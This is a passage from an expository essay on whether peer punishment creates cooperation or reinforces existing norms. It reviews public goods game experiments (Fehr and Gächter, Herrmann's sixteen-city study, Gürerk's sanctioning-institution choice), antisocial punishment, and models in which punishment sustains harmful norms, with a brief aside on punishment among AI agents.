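# Does punishment create cooperation or only strengthen existing norms? Evidence from human societies and AI agents

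## Public goods games, punishment and civic norms

A public good, such as street lighting or a clean river, benefits every member of a group, whether or not they helped pay for it. Because it is hard to exclude people who don't pay, each person does best by letting others pay, but if everyone does this, the group goes without the good. Economists call this the free-rider problem and study it in the laboratory with small games played for real money. One remedy they have tried is peer punishment, in which players can pay to reduce another member's earnings.

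The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published experiments in 2000 and 2002 that set the pattern for later work. In these experiments, contributions rose once players could punish. Later results are much less uniform. In *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, Balliet and Van Lange (2013) report that punishment works well in Denmark and China but hardly at all in Turkey and South Africa. One reason they give is that people in some societies punish those who contribute more than they do.

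The effect of punishment also depends on the rules of the game. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran 360 versions of the game, half with punishment and half without, on 7,100 people from two online platforms. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But punishment costs both sides money, so it did not always raise earnings. On a scale where 0 is a group that contributes nothing and 1 is a group that contributes everything, its effect ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% loss, depending on the version. In a second, pre-registered wave with more groups per version, the range was from a 29% improvement to a 44% loss.

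The same right to punish leaves some groups better off and others worse off. A government or firm could introduce punishment anywhere and expect results if punishment creates cooperation by itself. But if it only strengthens the norms a group already has, introducing it gives people who resent contributors a way to hurt them. Anyone who designs a shared environment for AI agents also has to decide whether to let the agents punish each other.

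### The game and its payoffs

Much of the evidence comes from one design, the public goods game with a punishment stage. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used a typical version to compare students in sixteen cities. Four anonymous players each receive 20 tokens and decide simultaneously how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who contributed nothing. In the punishment stage, the players see what the others contributed, and each may assign every other player up to 10 deduction points. Each point costs the sender one token and takes three from the receiver, who does not learn who sent it. The same four people play ten rounds.

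In symbols, player *i* earns in one round

*earnings of i = 20 − cᵢ + 0.4 × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) − sᵢ − 3rᵢ*

where *cᵢ* is the player's contribution, *sᵢ* the number of points the player sends and *rᵢ* the number the player receives from the other three together. The 0.4 is a multiplier of 1.6 divided by the group size of four. Any such game poses the same dilemma as long as a token returns less than one token to its contributor and more than one to the group as a whole.

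When three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the project holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player. The three contributors end up with 24 tokens each, and the free rider, who kept 20, has 44. (These figures come from the worked example in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, a German experiment with the same payoffs.) If all four contributed everything, each would earn 32, so the free rider gains 12 tokens by holding back and reduces each of the others' earnings by 8.

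If each contributor now sends the free rider two points, the contributors drop to 22 tokens each. The free rider receives six points, loses 18 tokens and ends with 26, which is less than the 32 that contributing would have brought. The punishment costs the group 24 tokens in total, six from the contributors and 18 from the free rider. If the free rider contributes fully from then on, the group earns 12 tokens more per round than it did before the punishment and recovers the loss after two rounds. A group that has to punish in every round may never recover it, so earnings can fall even as contributions rise.

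The example assumes that someone will pay to punish. In a single round, a player who cares only about money never would, because the punisher bears the cost while the whole group shares any improvement. Balliet and Van Lange describe this as a second-order dilemma, in which people can free-ride on punishment by others. Anyone who claims that punishment creates cooperation therefore has to explain why some people pay to punish.

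### When punishment makes contributing pay

Suppose a player considers contributing one more token. The token costs 1 and returns 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. Each deduction point costs its receiver 3 tokens. If the extra token lowers the number of points the player receives by *d*, it saves 3*d* tokens. Contributing it pays when 3*d* is greater than 0.6, that is, when

*d > 0.2.*

A player who goes from contributing nothing to contributing 20 tokens has a net loss of 12 tokens, and comes out ahead only by avoiding more than four punishment points. With other payoffs, the threshold in points per token contributed is one minus the return per token, divided by the number of tokens each point removes. If each point removed only one token, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.6.

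The condition depends on the difference between the punishment that low and high contributors receive, not on the total amount of punishment. The table shows this with invented numbers. One player chooses a contribution while the other three contribute 20, 10 and 0. In group A, only players who gave more than this player send punishment points. Group B punishes free riding in the same way, but players who gave less also send points, two if this player contributes 10 and four if this player contributes 20.

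| Contribution | Earnings before punishment | Points received, group A | Final earnings, group A | Points received, group B | Final earnings, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 5 | 11 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 8 |

Each extra token a player contributes in group A avoids 0.3 points in punishment, so the player does best by contributing everything. In group B it avoids only 0.1 points, so the player does best by contributing nothing. Both groups punish a complete free rider equally, but group B punishes more overall and gets lower contributions.

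Fu and Putterman, in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, used data from the sixteen cities to estimate how much real players changed their contributions in the round after being punished. In Boston, each punishment point given to a below-average contributor was associated with an increase of about 1.7 tokens, while each point given to someone at or above the average was associated with almost no change. In Muscat, Oman, the corresponding figures were an increase of 0.5 tokens and a decrease of 0.6. Some of the increase may not be due to punishment, because players tend to move towards the group average anyway. When Fu and Putterman allowed for each player's rank in the group, a point given to a below-average contributor was still associated with an increase of 0.93 tokens in the eight cities with the least punishment of cooperators, and of 0.33 in the eight with the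 most.

### Antisocial punishment and conditional cooperation

Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial when its target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Because this definition compares the target with the punisher rather than with the group, it can give odd results. Suppose four group members contribute 0, 5, 15 and 20, for an average of 10. If the player who gave nothing punishes the one who gave 5, the punishment counts as antisocial, even though the target gave less than average and may well contribute more as a result. Punishment of the player who gave 15 by the one who gave 20 doesn't count as antisocial, even though the target gave more than average. Using the group average as the standard instead makes little difference when comparing cities, since Fu and Putterman found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two measures. The definition also applies regardless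 of motive. Some people who punish an equal or higher contributor want revenge, while others may simply want everyone to give more.

A conditional cooperator is a person who contributes if others do. Experimenters commonly identify such people by asking each participant before play how many tokens they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. They classify participants whose contributions rise with the others' average as conditional cooperators, and those who would always give zero as free riders. Conditional cooperation is different from a norm, because someone may match what others give and think no worse of those who give nothing. A group of conditional cooperators can settle at a high or low level of contributions, depending on what each member expects the others to give. A threat of punishment may raise contributions in such a group merely by changing those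 expectations.

### Two country scores

Researchers use two scores to relate behavior in the game to the society outside it. One of them, norms of civic cooperation, is a survey measure of how strongly a country's people condemn cheating the public. In *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?*, Knack and Keefer (1997) built indicators of civic norms for 29 market economies from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Herrmann and colleagues used the same poll's questions on tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging on public transport. Respondents rate each act from 1 (fully justified) to 10 (never justified), and the country score reflects the average citizen's answers.

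The countries in the sixteen-city experiment had civic norm scores between 6.91 and 9.79, nearly the whole range of the 81 countries with data (6.75 to 9.81). All of these scores are well into the disapproving half of the scale, so even in countries with "weak" civic norms, the average citizen disapproves of cheating, only less firmly. The scores are based on what people tell an interviewer, which may differ from what they do, and they describe a country's residents at large rather than the undergraduates who played the game.

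The rule of law index comes from the World Bank. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, define it as perceptions of how far people respect and follow society's rules, especially regarding contracts, property rights, the police, the courts and the likelihood of crime. The Bank's staff combine existing surveys and expert assessments into a weighted average, giving more weight to sources that agree with one another. On the scale that Herrmann and colleagues used, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, the countries in their experiment ranged from −1.23 to 1.96. In 2025 the Bank added a scale from 0 to 100 and recalculated every year back to 1996, so today's figures for those countries may differ from the ones in the 2008 analysis. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Bank advises readers to disregard a difference between two countries whose margins of error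 overlap.

The two scores do not cleanly separate norms from institutions. The rule of law index covers whether people follow the rules as well as whether courts enforce them, so a country will score higher if its citizens obey out of conviction, even if its judges are no different. Knack and Keefer also found stronger civic norms in countries whose institutions restrain the chief executive. A correlation between either score and behavior in the laboratory therefore does not show whether norms or institutions explain that behavior.

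### Creator or amplifier?

An enforcement institution is a creator if it produces cooperation whatever norms the group starts with. Because this claim covers all starting norms, it is easy to test. Researchers can study groups whose members do not much mind free riding, give only some of them the institution, and compare contributions over time. If the groups with the institution do no better, it is not a creator, even if it performs well in Boston.

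An enforcement institution is an amplifier if it moves a group further towards conduct its members already approve of. Calling it an amplifier is wrong if cooperation rises and stays up in groups that did not approve of it beforehand, or if punishment leads a group to abandon a harmful practice that its members endorse. Bad norms are therefore a useful test. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) examined whether punishment sustains inefficient norms as well as cooperative ones, using a game in which contributing is wasteful for the group. Punishment did promote enforcement of the inefficient norm, as the paper's title indicates.

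Testing the claim that punishment only amplifies existing norms requires measuring those norms before punishment starts. Otherwise, the claim's defenders can say that whatever conduct emerges is what the group wanted all along. Comparisons between countries have a milder version of this problem. The average citizen in every country condemns cheating to some degree, so if cooperation rises in a low-scoring country, punishment may have created it or amplified a weak norm. Groups that are indifferent to free riding or favour it provide sharper tests.

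The phrase "the group's norms" is also ambiguous. Balliet and Van Lange set out two rival arguments about trust, the belief that other people mean well. The first is that punishment should be most effective in low-trust societies, because people there expect others to contribute only under threat. The second is that it should be most effective in high-trust societies, where people count on one another to punish free riders. Punished free riders in these societies feel guilty and reform, whereas in a low-trust society they may get angry and retaliate.

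The second argument conflates the norms of punishers with the norms of the people they punish. Punishers' norms determine whom they punish, and therefore whether contributing an extra token avoids a loss of more than 0.2 points. Targets' norms determine how they respond to punishment. Someone who accepts the rebuke may contribute more even when doing so would not increase their payoff, and someone who rejects it may refuse even when it would.

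In peer punishment games, the same four people punish and are punished, so a country's civic norm score cannot separate the norms of the punishers from those of the people they punish. Central enforcement, in which an official or an automatic rule does the punishing, can separate them. For example, an honest ticket inspector may work among passengers who see nothing wrong with dodging fares, and a corrupt inspector may work among passengers who think it is wrong. An automatic rule has no norms, though its author had some.

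This evidence can be read in three ways. The first is that punishment creates cooperation, because it makes free riding expensive even for people who see nothing wrong with it. The second is that punishment strengthens whatever norms prevail, because people punish what they already dislike. The third is that cooperation depends on the rules of enforcement, such as who may punish, how much punishing costs, and whether players can talk to one another, so the same people may cooperate under some rules and fail under others. The success of punishment among students in Zurich or Boston fits all three views, because those students have strong civic norms and play a game in which punishing is cheap. The views make different predictions for groups with weak norms and good rules, and for groups with strong norms and bad rules.

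## The view that punishment creates cooperation

People who think punishment creates cooperation point out that cooperation declines without it. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of twelve experiments in which players could not punish. Players gave an average of 40 to 60% of their tokens in the first rounds, but 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round.

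*Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces this decline to imperfect conditional cooperation, meaning that many people want to contribute somewhat less than others do. Suppose everyone gives 10 tokens in the first round, and each player then gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round. By the tenth round, each player gives about 1.3 tokens, even though the group has no free riders. Free riders in real groups speed up the decline. Without punishment, a player who resents them can respond only by giving less, which hurts the other contributors just as much. Punishment lets that player target the free riders and keep contributing.

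### Punishment among strangers

Thomas Hobbes argued that agreements mean little unless some power enforces them. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) examined whether a group could enforce its own agreements. They used a game about a common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a grazing range, which many people share and each person's use depletes. They compared communication alone (once or repeatedly), repeated opportunities to sanction each other, and one round of communication followed by repeated opportunities to sanction. In their view, people who share such resources often make credible commitments without an outside authority.

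Fehr and Gächter noted that even selfish players might have punished others in these groups to get better treatment later, because the groups stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and their members could build reputations. To remove that motive, they ran three sessions in Zurich in which a computer sorted the students into new groups of four every round. In two further sessions the groups stayed together, but the screen listed the other members' contributions in random order so that nobody could build a reputation.

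All 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some in one order and some in the other. Contributions paid off as in the game described earlier. Each punishment point removed 10% of the target's earnings for the round, and points became more expensive as a player sent more of them to one person. If all players cared only about money, and knew this about each other, nobody would punish or contribute in the last round. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first.

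The students behaved quite differently. The table gives their average contributions out of 20 tokens, and the effect of punishment on group earnings in the last round.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment | Change in last-round earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 | about +10% |
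| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 | about +20% |

When punishment became possible after ten rounds without it, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone had punished. When punishment was removed, contributions fell at once. Fehr and Gächter also looked at the students who had given nothing in more than five of the ten rounds without punishment. They made up about half of the students in changing groups and a fifth of those in fixed groups. With punishment, these students gave 10 to 12 tokens more. This is strong evidence for the creator view, because the students brought the same norms to both conditions and only the rules changed.

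Students in the changing groups had a small chance of meeting the same people again. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in the working-paper version of *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, report two more sessions, with 48 students, in which no two players ever met twice. Contributions were slightly lower than in the other changing groups, but the difference was not statistically significant, and players punished low contributors just as heavily. If a punished free rider contributes more under these conditions, only that player's later partners benefit, not the punisher, so economists call such punishment altruistic.

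Punishment also rose as a player's contribution fell further below the others' average, by about 0.24 points per token in changing groups and 0.42 in fixed ones. Each point took about three tokens from a typical low contributor, so the earlier threshold of 0.2 points per token is a rough guide here, and both figures exceed it. Players who were punished after keeping some of their tokens gave more in the next round in 78% of cases in changing groups and 89% in fixed ones.

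However, this incentive stopped at the group average, because giving more than that did not reduce a player's punishment any further. Punishment of this kind moves low contributors towards what the rest of the group gives, and something else has to set that level. Eight of the ten fixed groups ended at or very near full contribution, but the other two averaged 13.5 and 10.5 tokens in the last round. No common standard emerged in the changing groups, where only 14% of players chose the most frequent last-round contribution, 15 tokens. A supporter of the amplifier view can fairly ask where the high standard in the eight successful groups came from.

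### Choosing a group with sanctions

The Zurich students could not choose whether their group allowed punishment. If given a choice, people who dislike punishment might leave for a group without it, and then punishment could not sustain cooperation for long. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment on this question that Gürerk had published a year earlier with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach.

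They recruited 84 students in Erfurt, Germany, and divided them into seven populations of twelve. At the start of each of 30 rounds, every student chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. The members of each group then played the public goods game together, with the same 20 tokens each and the same multiplier as before. Afterwards, everyone received another 20 tokens. Students in the sanction-free group kept them, while those in the sanctioning group could spend them on each other. Each token spent either took three tokens from another member or gave that member one. If nobody punished, each student earned 40 tokens in a round when nobody contributed and 52 when everybody contributed fully. After each round, the students saw anonymous results from both groups.

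In the first round, only 37% chose the sanctioning group. They gave 12.7 tokens on average, compared with 7.3 in the sanction-free group. Almost half of them gave at least 15, and nearly three quarters of these high contributors also punished. Earnings in the sanctioning group averaged 38.1 tokens, less than if its members had all done nothing, compared with 44.4 in the sanction-free group. Free riders in the sanction-free group earned the most, averaging 49.7.

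In the second round, more students copied them. But free riders depend on other members' contributions, so their earnings fell as contributions in the sanction-free group fell. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free riders in the sanction-free group, and students switched to the sanctioning group to earn more. By the tenth round, its members were giving about 90% of their tokens. In the last round, 93% of all students chose the sanctioning group and gave 19.4 tokens on average. The few who remained in the sanction-free group gave nothing or almost nothing.

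The strongest evidence is how much students changed their contributions when they switched groups. When they entered the sanctioning group, 80% gave more than they had in the previous round, and 27% went from giving nothing to giving everything. When they left it, 71% gave less, and 17% went from giving everything to giving nothing. Such abrupt changes are hard to explain by the students' character or upbringing. In addition, 63% always punished immediately after joining the sanctioning group, although they could have left this to others. Gürerk interprets this as conformity, with newcomers adopting the group's customs of contributing and punishing. If he is right, the institution attracted free riders and led many of them to punish others.

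The sanctioning group could reward as well as punish, so rewards might have caused some of the cooperation. Gürerk tested the two separately in a follow-up. A group that could only punish did as well as one that could do both. In a group that could only reward, contributions began fairly high and then declined.

The students chose their own groups, which is a more serious problem for the view that punishment creates cooperation. High contributors who punished made up only 13% of all students in the first round, but because they chose the same group, they made up about 35% of its members. This was enough to set the standard for everyone who joined later. If students had been assigned to groups at random, the same minority might have found punishing free riders too expensive to continue.

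The main result has held up well. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a repetition of the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The researchers decided in advance to count a result as a success if, in the last round, the sanctioning group attracted at least three quarters of participants and had both higher contributions and higher earnings than the other group. Five laboratories met every criterion. In Warsaw the difference in earnings was not statistically significant, and in Oxford only 64% chose the sanctioning group and the two groups earned almost the same. Cooperation varied a good deal even among the five successes. Members of the sanctioning group gave 19.8 tokens in Zurich but only 10.7 in Valencia, although more than 90% of participants had joined it in both cities.

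### How a threat replaces punishment

According to Fehr and Gächter, the threat of punishment leads two kinds of people to contribute for different reasons. Free riders contribute because they expect to lose money otherwise. Conditional cooperators may not need the threat themselves, but they contribute because it reassures them that the free riders will. Once both groups contribute, little punishment is needed. In a model by Fehr and the economist Klaus Schmidt, a few selfish players can ruin cooperation among a fair-minded majority when nobody can punish, but a few players willing to punish can sustain full cooperation when they are able to. The view that punishment creates cooperation therefore requires some people who will punish and others who believe they will, but not a public-spirited majority.

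To see why players might believe the threat, Fehr and Gächter gave a questionnaire to 33 people who had not taken part in the experiment. Respondents imagined meeting a group member who had contributed 2 francs when they and the others had contributed between 14 and 18. They rated their anger at 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. When they imagined being the free rider, they expected the others' anger to be 6.3. People who expect that much anger may well contribute before anyone punishes them, which fits the immediate jump in contributions in Zurich. But when the other members had contributed only 3 to 7 francs, respondents gave an anger rating of 3.8 for the same 2-franc contribution. People's readiness to punish seems to depend on what their group already does, which fits the amplifier view better.

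Gürerk points out that rewards work differently from punishment. A group has to keep paying rewards to people who already contribute, but it pays for punishment only when someone breaks the norm, so it spends less on punishment as the threat becomes more effective.

This is also how defenders of the creator view answer the objection that punishment wastes more than it gains. Punishment lowers earnings at first and raises them later. In Zurich, groups with punishment earned roughly 40% less in the first round than those without it. Fixed groups with punishment were ahead from the fourth round on, but groups whose members changed were ahead only in the last two of the ten rounds, so the experiment ended just as they had begun to earn more. Once a group contributes fully and no longer needs to punish, each player earns 12 tokens more per round than in a group of free riders, and over a long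 enough period almost any initial loss becomes small by comparison.

The Erfurt experiment, which ran for 30 rounds, supports this. By the last round the sanctioning group achieved 96% of the possible gains from cooperation. Towards the end, contributors who punished earned less than 2% below those who left punishing to others, so the second-order dilemma had almost disappeared. Gürerk also found that showing new participants how earlier ones had fared can reduce the early losses. These participants were less reluctant to join the punishing group, reached full cooperation sooner and punished less along the way.

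The argument depends on punishment dying away, which doesn't always happen. In the last round in Zurich, fixed groups earned only about 20% more than groups without punishment. Their contributions alone would have put them about 41% ahead, so punishment was still using up around half of the gain. The 2023 repetition shows that even 30 rounds may not be enough. The last-round contributions and earnings reported by Lo Iacono and colleagues imply that members of the sanctioning group were still losing about 6 tokens each to punishment in Oxford and 5 in Warsaw, including what they spent punishing others, compared with less than 2 in Zurich. Members in Oxford and Warsaw contributed much more than people outside the group, but their earnings fell short because the threat of punishment had not replaced actual punishment.

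### Where the participants came from

By 2008, nearly all the evidence for the creator view came from people in the United States and Western Europe, many of them university students. Lo Iacono and colleagues planned sessions in Santiago de Chile and Abu Dhabi but cancelled them because of the pandemic. They mention a similar experiment that confirmed the main findings in Turkey, where Balliet and Van Lange found that punishment hardly works. Perhaps punishment works there when people can choose their group, though that experiment used somewhat different settings and involved members of the original team.

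This is a narrow basis for a claim about all starting norms. Without punishment, cooperation among the Zurich students collapsed, so whatever norms they had were not enough to sustain it. But no experiment confined to such students could show whether punishment would have been enough without those norms. That question remained open until Herrmann and colleagues ran the game in sixteen cities.

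## The view that punishment strengthens existing norms

Herrmann's team tested whether people from different societies would cooperate and punish differently under identical rules. Until then, large comparisons between cultures had come mostly from bargaining games that people in small-scale societies played once. Researchers cannot tell from a single round whether a group settles at a high or a low level of cooperation, so the team used the repeated game described earlier. They recruited 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities, who usually did not know each other. The students were of similar age and came from middle-class or upper-middle-class homes, so differences between the cities are less likely to reflect age or wealth. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The creator view predicts higher contributions with punishment in all sixteen cities, while the amplifier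 view predicts them only where people already disapproved of free riding.

### Results from sixteen cities

The table lists eight of the cities, from least to most antisocial punishment. Contributions are out of 20 tokens, averaged over ten rounds. The number of students in each city is calculated from the number of observations in Fu and Putterman's analysis of the same data.

| City | Students | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Change |
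|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 56 | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 40 | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 56 | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Copenhagen | 68 | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Samara (Russia) | 152 | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 48 | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 44 | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 52 | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Without punishment, the city averages lay between 4.9 and 11.5 tokens, and contributions fell over the ten rounds almost everywhere. Punishment stopped this decline in every city. In about half of them contributions stayed near their first-round level, and in the others they rose. But the city averages were much further apart than without punishment, ranging from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. The increase over the game without punishment was at least weakly significant in 11 of the 16 cities. In the other five, contributions did not change significantly, whereas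 they had always increased in earlier experiments with similar rules in the United States and Western Europe.

Students in all sixteen cities punished free riders to a similar degree, but antisocial punishment varied far more between cities. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower average contributions (rank correlation −0.90) and a smaller gain over the game without punishment (rank correlation −0.76).

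Antisocial punishment also goes with low cooperation among groups of students within the same city, so national character can't be the whole explanation. Herrmann and colleagues related each group's contributions in rounds two to ten to its contributions in round one and to the punishment its members handed out. On average, one more point of antisocial punishment went with 2.2 fewer tokens contributed, and one more point of punishment for free riding went with 0.5 more. When they allowed for differences between the cities, the figures were 1.3 fewer and 0.5 more. Some of the influence may run the other way, since members of a group that cooperates badly have more to quarrel about.

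*Anti-social Punishment*, an internet forum summary of these results, describes such punishment as almost non-existent in the West and common in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Greece. That is roughly right, but students in Chengdu, China, engaged in less of it than students in Zurich, Bonn or Copenhagen. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, measured targets' contributions in absolute terms rather than relative to the punisher's, and found that contributing more did not bring more punishment in any city. It made no significant difference in Riyadh and Muscat, and brought less punishment in the other fourteen cities. Free riders did sometimes punish cooperators, but they punished other free riders more often. Antisocial punishment therefore weakened the incentive to contribute without reversing it. That can be enough to ruin cooperation, because contributing more raises a player's earnings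 only if each extra token avoids more than 0.2 points of punishment.

### Melbourne and the meaning of "existing norms"

The sixteen-city experiment does not support the view that punishment magnifies whatever cooperation a society already has. Students in Melbourne contributed the least without punishment, but nearly three times as much with it, the largest gain of any city. Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston when nobody could punish, and punishment did not raise their contributions. In Dnipropetrovsk, Ukraine, students contributed an average of 10.6 tokens without punishment, the second highest of the sixteen cities, and punishment raised that average by only 0.3.

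The published city averages don't suggest that punishment magnified existing cooperation. If it had, the cities with the highest contributions without punishment should have gained most from it, but the rank correlation between those contributions and the gain, calculated from the averages, is about −0.1. This figure is rough because a city whose groups happened to do badly without punishment will seem to gain more from it, and Melbourne had only ten groups. Copenhagen also had less room to improve than Melbourne did.

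Melbourne and Muscat differed in whom people punished. Students in Melbourne punished free riders and mostly left contributors alone; only Boston had less antisocial punishment. Fu and Putterman estimate that each punishment point a below-average contributor received in Melbourne was associated with a contribution increase of about 0.9 tokens in the next round, compared with 0.3 in Athens.

Ideas about who was entitled to punish also seem to have differed between cities. When a below-average contributor received a punishment point, the chance that it came from someone who had given more was about 90% in the more cooperative cities and 75% in the less cooperative ones. Part of this gap arises because players in the two sets of cities faced different situations, so Fu and Putterman also counted how often players used the opportunities they had. In the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment,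 players took 28.5% of their chances to punish a below-average contributor who had given at least as much as they had, compared with 16.5% in the other eight. Perhaps students in Boston or Melbourne felt more strongly than students in Athens or Muscat that they should contribute more than someone before criticising them.

The amplifier view therefore has to be about what people approve of, not what they do. Someone may believe that everyone ought to contribute and still give almost nothing once others stop, because supporting free riders seems worse than having no public good. A group of such people looks selfish until its members can punish. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) supports this reading. It compares the account that people punish defection however common it is with the account that they punish departures from what most others do, and the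 results favoured the first. If the second were true, punishment would keep contributions low in a group where nearly everyone had stopped contributing.

However, the main evidence that Melbourne's students approved of contributing is that they punished those who didn't. Defenders of the view that punishment creates cooperation can cite Melbourne too, because it was the least cooperative city in the experiment without punishment and rose to eighth of sixteen with it. Deciding between the two readings requires a separate measure of people's norms.

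### Civic norms and the rule of law

The country scores for civic norms and the rule of law are a crude measure of this kind. Herrmann and colleagues used them to predict how heavily students punished, controlling for the round, the students' backgrounds, and what the punisher, the target and the other group members had contributed. The table gives the change in punishment for each additional point on a country's score.

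| Country score | Punishment of free riders | Antisocial punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Civic norms, used alone | +0.41 | −1.09 |
| Rule of law, used alone | +0.16 (not significant) | −0.64 |
| Civic norms, with rule of law in the same analysis | +0.37 | −0.74 |
| Rule of law, with civic norms in the same analysis | +0.07 (not significant) | −0.62 |

These coefficients measure changes in an underlying tendency to punish, not in deduction points. Players sent no points in most cases, so a Tobit regression was used to estimate this tendency, which becomes visible only when it is strong enough. The two scores can be compared by multiplying each coefficient by the distance between the lowest and highest country, and by this measure they matter about equally. Moving from the weakest to the strongest civic norms in the sample lowers the tendency towards antisocial punishment by about 2.1 units, and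 moving from the weakest to the strongest rule of law lowers it by about 2.0.

Students from countries whose citizens condemn cheating more firmly punished free riders more and contributors less. The view that punishment strengthens existing norms requires both patterns. Students from countries with a stronger rule of law also punished contributors less, but the rule of law had no clear connection with how heavily they punished free riders.

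Herrmann and colleagues conclude that opportunities to punish benefit society only if strong norms of cooperation accompany them. "Only if" is a strong phrase for this evidence. The antisocial punishment analysis uses nearly 20,000 observations but at most fifteen different country scores, because Zurich and St. Gallen are both in Switzerland. The reported margins of error are calculated as if each group of four were independent, but groups in one country may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to either score, so the results are probably less certain than they appear. The correlation also cannot show that weak norms cause antisocial punishment, since people might punish out of revenge, rivalry or distrust of generous strangers.

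### How punishment can hold any norm in place

There is also a theoretical case for the amplifier view, which predates the laboratory evidence. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) models a population in which more successful behaviors become more common. Some strategies in the model are moralistic. A moralist does whatever the norm requires and punishes both people who don't and people who fail to punish. If punishment hurts enough, a population of moralists is stable, because anyone who behaves differently does worse.

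A simplified version of the argument uses the payoffs of the public goods game. Suppose all four members of a group are moralists, the norm is to contribute all 20 tokens, and each moralist assigns two punishment points to anyone who breaks it.

As in the earlier example, a member who contributes nothing gains 12 tokens and then loses 18 to punishment. In general, following the norm pays when

*(n − 1) × p > c − b*

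where *n* is the size of the group, *p* is the damage that each punisher does to an offender, *c* is the cost of following the norm and *b* is the part of the benefit that returns to the person who follows it.

The moralists still face the second-order dilemma, since each of them could leave the punishing to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that private gains from punishing do not remove this dilemma. If individuals gain more than they lose by punishing, punishment may spread at first, but it cannot become more than moderately common.

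Moralists solve this problem by treating a failure to punish as an offence. Suppose one member keeps the 20 tokens and another lets it pass. The remaining two members each send two points to the one who let it pass, who saved two tokens by not punishing and now loses 12. The same threat applies to anyone who fails to punish a non-punisher, and so on without end. Once everyone complies, members give up almost nothing to maintain these threats. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) builds on a similar point. When free riders become rare, contributors still give up as much as before but punishers give up less, so a weaker force is enough to keep people punishing.

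Punishment can also sustain a harmful norm. If each token in the project paid 0.2 tokens to each member instead of 0.4, the group would get back only 0.8 tokens for every token contributed, so it would lose by contributing. A free rider would gain 16 tokens instead of 12 but still lose 18 to punishment, so everyone would go on contributing. Each member would end up with 16 tokens per round, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. This can happen because the condition above counts only the small part of the benefit that returns to the contributor, not the benefit to the whole group. Moralists could just as well enforce a rule against contributing, or a dress code, which is the "anything else" in the title.

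This argument assumes that moralists are already common. In the original game, a free rider gains 12 tokens and loses 6 if only one of the other three members punishes, so he still comes out 6 tokens ahead. A lone moralist therefore pays 6 tokens a round to punish three people who have no reason to change. The model explains how punishment preserves an established norm much better than it explains how the norm became established. The usual summary of the sixteen-city experiment is that punishment helps societies with good norms and fails in the rest. The model is bleaker, because in it punishment is just as effective at preserving terrible norms.

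The laboratory games leave out an important part of this mechanism, because punishment in the sixteen cities was anonymous and nobody could punish a member for failing to punish. Many players punished anyway, for reasons the model does not rely on, such as anger. The model also assumes that people stay in their group however much they lose by staying. Students in Erfurt could switch groups, and most went where earnings were higher, so a group there that enforced a wasteful norm would probably have lost its members.

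Theorists disagree about how far competition between groups weeds out bad norms. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020) treats such competition as a plausible explanation of large cooperative ventures such as irrigation systems and warfare. Once a group punishes violations, following its norm is in each member's own interest, and groups with more useful norms may prevail. In the model in *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* (2022), however, harmful norms are as likely to evolve as useful ones, because a norm's evolution depends on how much it burdens the individual, not on how it affects the group.

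### Enforcing a harmful norm in the laboratory

Klaus Abbink, Lata Gangadharan and colleagues looked for this effect in real groups in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*. They divided 232 students at Monash University into 58 groups of four, and each group played 20 rounds. In every round, each student received 30 units of money and could put up to 20 of them into a group project. The other ten ensured that students could afford to punish. Half of the groups could punish, at the usual price of one unit to take away three.

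In some groups, each unit contributed to the project paid every member 0.25 units, so contributions redistributed money without creating any. In other groups, it paid 0.20 units, so contributions lost a fifth of their value. If all four students in one of these groups contributed fully, each earned 26 units per round, compared with 30 if nobody contributed. The students had to pass a quiz on the rules and payoffs before they began, so confusion probably does not explain their choices.

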